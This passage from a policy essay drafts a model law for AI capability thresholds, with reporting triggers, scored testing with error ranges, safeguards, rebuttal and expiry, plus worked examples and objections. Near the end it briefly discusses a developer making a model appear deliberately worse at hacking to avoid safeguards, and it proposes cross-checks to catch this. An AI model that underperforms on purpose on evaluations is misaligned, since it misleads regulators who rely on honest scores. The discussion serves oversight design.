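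> 1. **Purpose.** This Part aims to prevent any single incident in which an AI model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A score is evidence of a model's abilities and does not define them.
> 2. **Reporting.** A developer must report a model and give the Institute access to it if training used more than 10^25 operations, more than five million people in the country use it each month, or the Agency designates it.
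> 3. **Testing.** The Institute must test the model for each ability in the Schedule and publish each score with its 95 per cent range. It must not combine the scores.
> 4. **Safeguards.** If the whole range for any ability is above the cutoff in the Schedule, the Agency must presume that the model needs the Schedule's safeguards. If the range includes the cutoff, the developer must limit access to the model while the Institute retests that ability with new tasks. If the new range still includes the cutoff, the Agency must decide within 60 days, based on all the evidence.
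> 5. **Rebuttal and designation.** A developer may rebut the presumption, and the Agency may designate any model. Each must rely on the kinds of evidence listed in the Schedule. The Agency must publish its reasons, and the developer may appeal to a court.
> 6. **Separation.** The Agency must not alter a score, and the Institute must not decide a model's duties.
> 7. **Expiry.** Each figure in sections 2 and 4 lapses after two years unless the Agency publishes fresh reasons for keeping or replacing it. Until it does, any developer that, together with its affiliates, spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research must report every new model, and the Agency must decide each case on all the evidence.

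Suppose the Schedule lists the four abilities from the earlier example, each with 200 test tasks and a cutoff of 0.70. The example now includes models C and D as well as A and B, and none of the four models has five million users.

| Model | Training compute | Highest score | 95 per cent range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^25 | 0.90 (hacking) | 0.86 to 0.94 | Safeguards, unless the developer rebuts |
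| B | 2 × 10^26 | 0.40 (all four) | 0.33 to 0.47 | Report and tests only |
| C | 2 × 10^25 | 0.68 (biological weapons) | 0.62 to 0.74 | Limited access and a retest |
| D | 4 × 10^24 | 0.85 (hacking) | 0.80 to 0.90 | Nothing until the Agency designates it |

The developer of model A could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model repeatedly fails to break into a realistic company network. The Agency might accept this evidence, because the tasks are only a proxy for real attacks.

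The Institute retests C on 600 new biology tasks, and C scores 0.64, with a range from 0.60 to 0.68. The whole range is now below the 0.70 cutoff, so the developer can lift the limits. If C had scored 0.71, the range would still have included the cutoff, and the Agency would have had to decide based on the other evidence.

D shows the clause's main weakness. The Agency might learn about D only when university researchers publish their own tests, months after D's release. It could then designate the model and require safeguards. But if the developer had already published the model for anyone to download, it could not add those safeguards to the copies people had downloaded.

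Going by training compute alone, the EU would presume that A, B and C have high-impact capabilities. California's law would cover only B, whose highest score is below those of the other three models.

### What governments have tried

No government appears to have used all these features together. Some have a long record outside AI, and others exist only in research papers.

| Feature | Tried so far | Still a proposal |
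|---|---|---|
| Harm defined in the law | California's SB 53 | |
| Compute combined with company size | SB 53, using revenue | Using AI research spending |
| Rebuttal and designation | In EU law, though the Commission does not appear to have designated a model | A fixed list of acceptable evidence |
| Number of users | EU law on online platforms; a criterion in Annex XIII | Monthly reports for each AI model |
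| Capability profile | Research on 15 models | Legal duties based on a profile |
| Error band | US death-penalty cases since 2014 | Bands for AI test scores |
| Separate measurers | METR's reviews of Anthropic, by agreement | A legal requirement to keep the roles apart |
| Expiry of the number | Expiry dates for whole statutes | Expiry of an AI threshold |

### Objections

Companies can fairly complain that the clause is less predictable than a plain compute threshold. A developer can tell in advance that it will have to report A, but not whether A will need costly safeguards. The Institute could reduce the uncertainty by publishing sample tasks and testing early versions, but an investor would still face more risk than under California's law.

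In the United States, the courts add to the uncertainty. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small, but they lost in 2011 because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024. *Legal Considerations* therefore advises Congress to explicitly authorise an agency to define such terms. It warns that an agency allowed to update a compute figure may not be allowed to switch to a different measure.

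Staffing is a more serious difficulty. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the EU unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 people. METR's study of Anthropic's research took about 27 person-weeks. If a full examination of a model took as much work, 36 people who did nothing else could complete about 60 a year. Rebuttals, retests and court appeals would reduce that number. Röttger and colleagues add that checking for bias and checking for dangerous abilities require different experts.

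A small regulator should start with one or two abilities and set the reporting threshold by how many models it can examine. It could also rely more on company spending, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. A complicated law that nobody has time to apply would be worse than a crude one, because officials would fall back on whichever number was easiest to read.

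The power to designate models could also let officials punish companies they dislike. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, alleges that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Published reasons and a right of appeal make abuse harder, but a court case can take longer than a model stays on the market. A plain number gives officials much less room for favouritism. Where courts are weak or the regulator is not independent, a legislature may reasonably accept a cruder measure and leave out the power to designate.

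Profiles can also be reified. An official who sees "evading control: 0.4" may imagine a quantity of deceitfulness inside the model, and four such scores can mislead as easily as one. Researchers divide AI abilities in different ways, and the ADeLe Team say the initial choice matters little if the resulting scores predict performance, which is a good reason to treat the categories as tools. The Institute should regularly test whether each score predicts success on realistic new tasks, and drop any that does not.

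Developers may also find a profile easier to game than a total. A's developer could escape the safeguards by making the model appear worse only at hacking, without lowering its scores on other tests that customers care about. Hidden tasks and independent retests would help, but the Agency should also compare the hacking score with the model's ordinary programming results. It should retest any model that repairs complex software but cannot find a simple security flaw.
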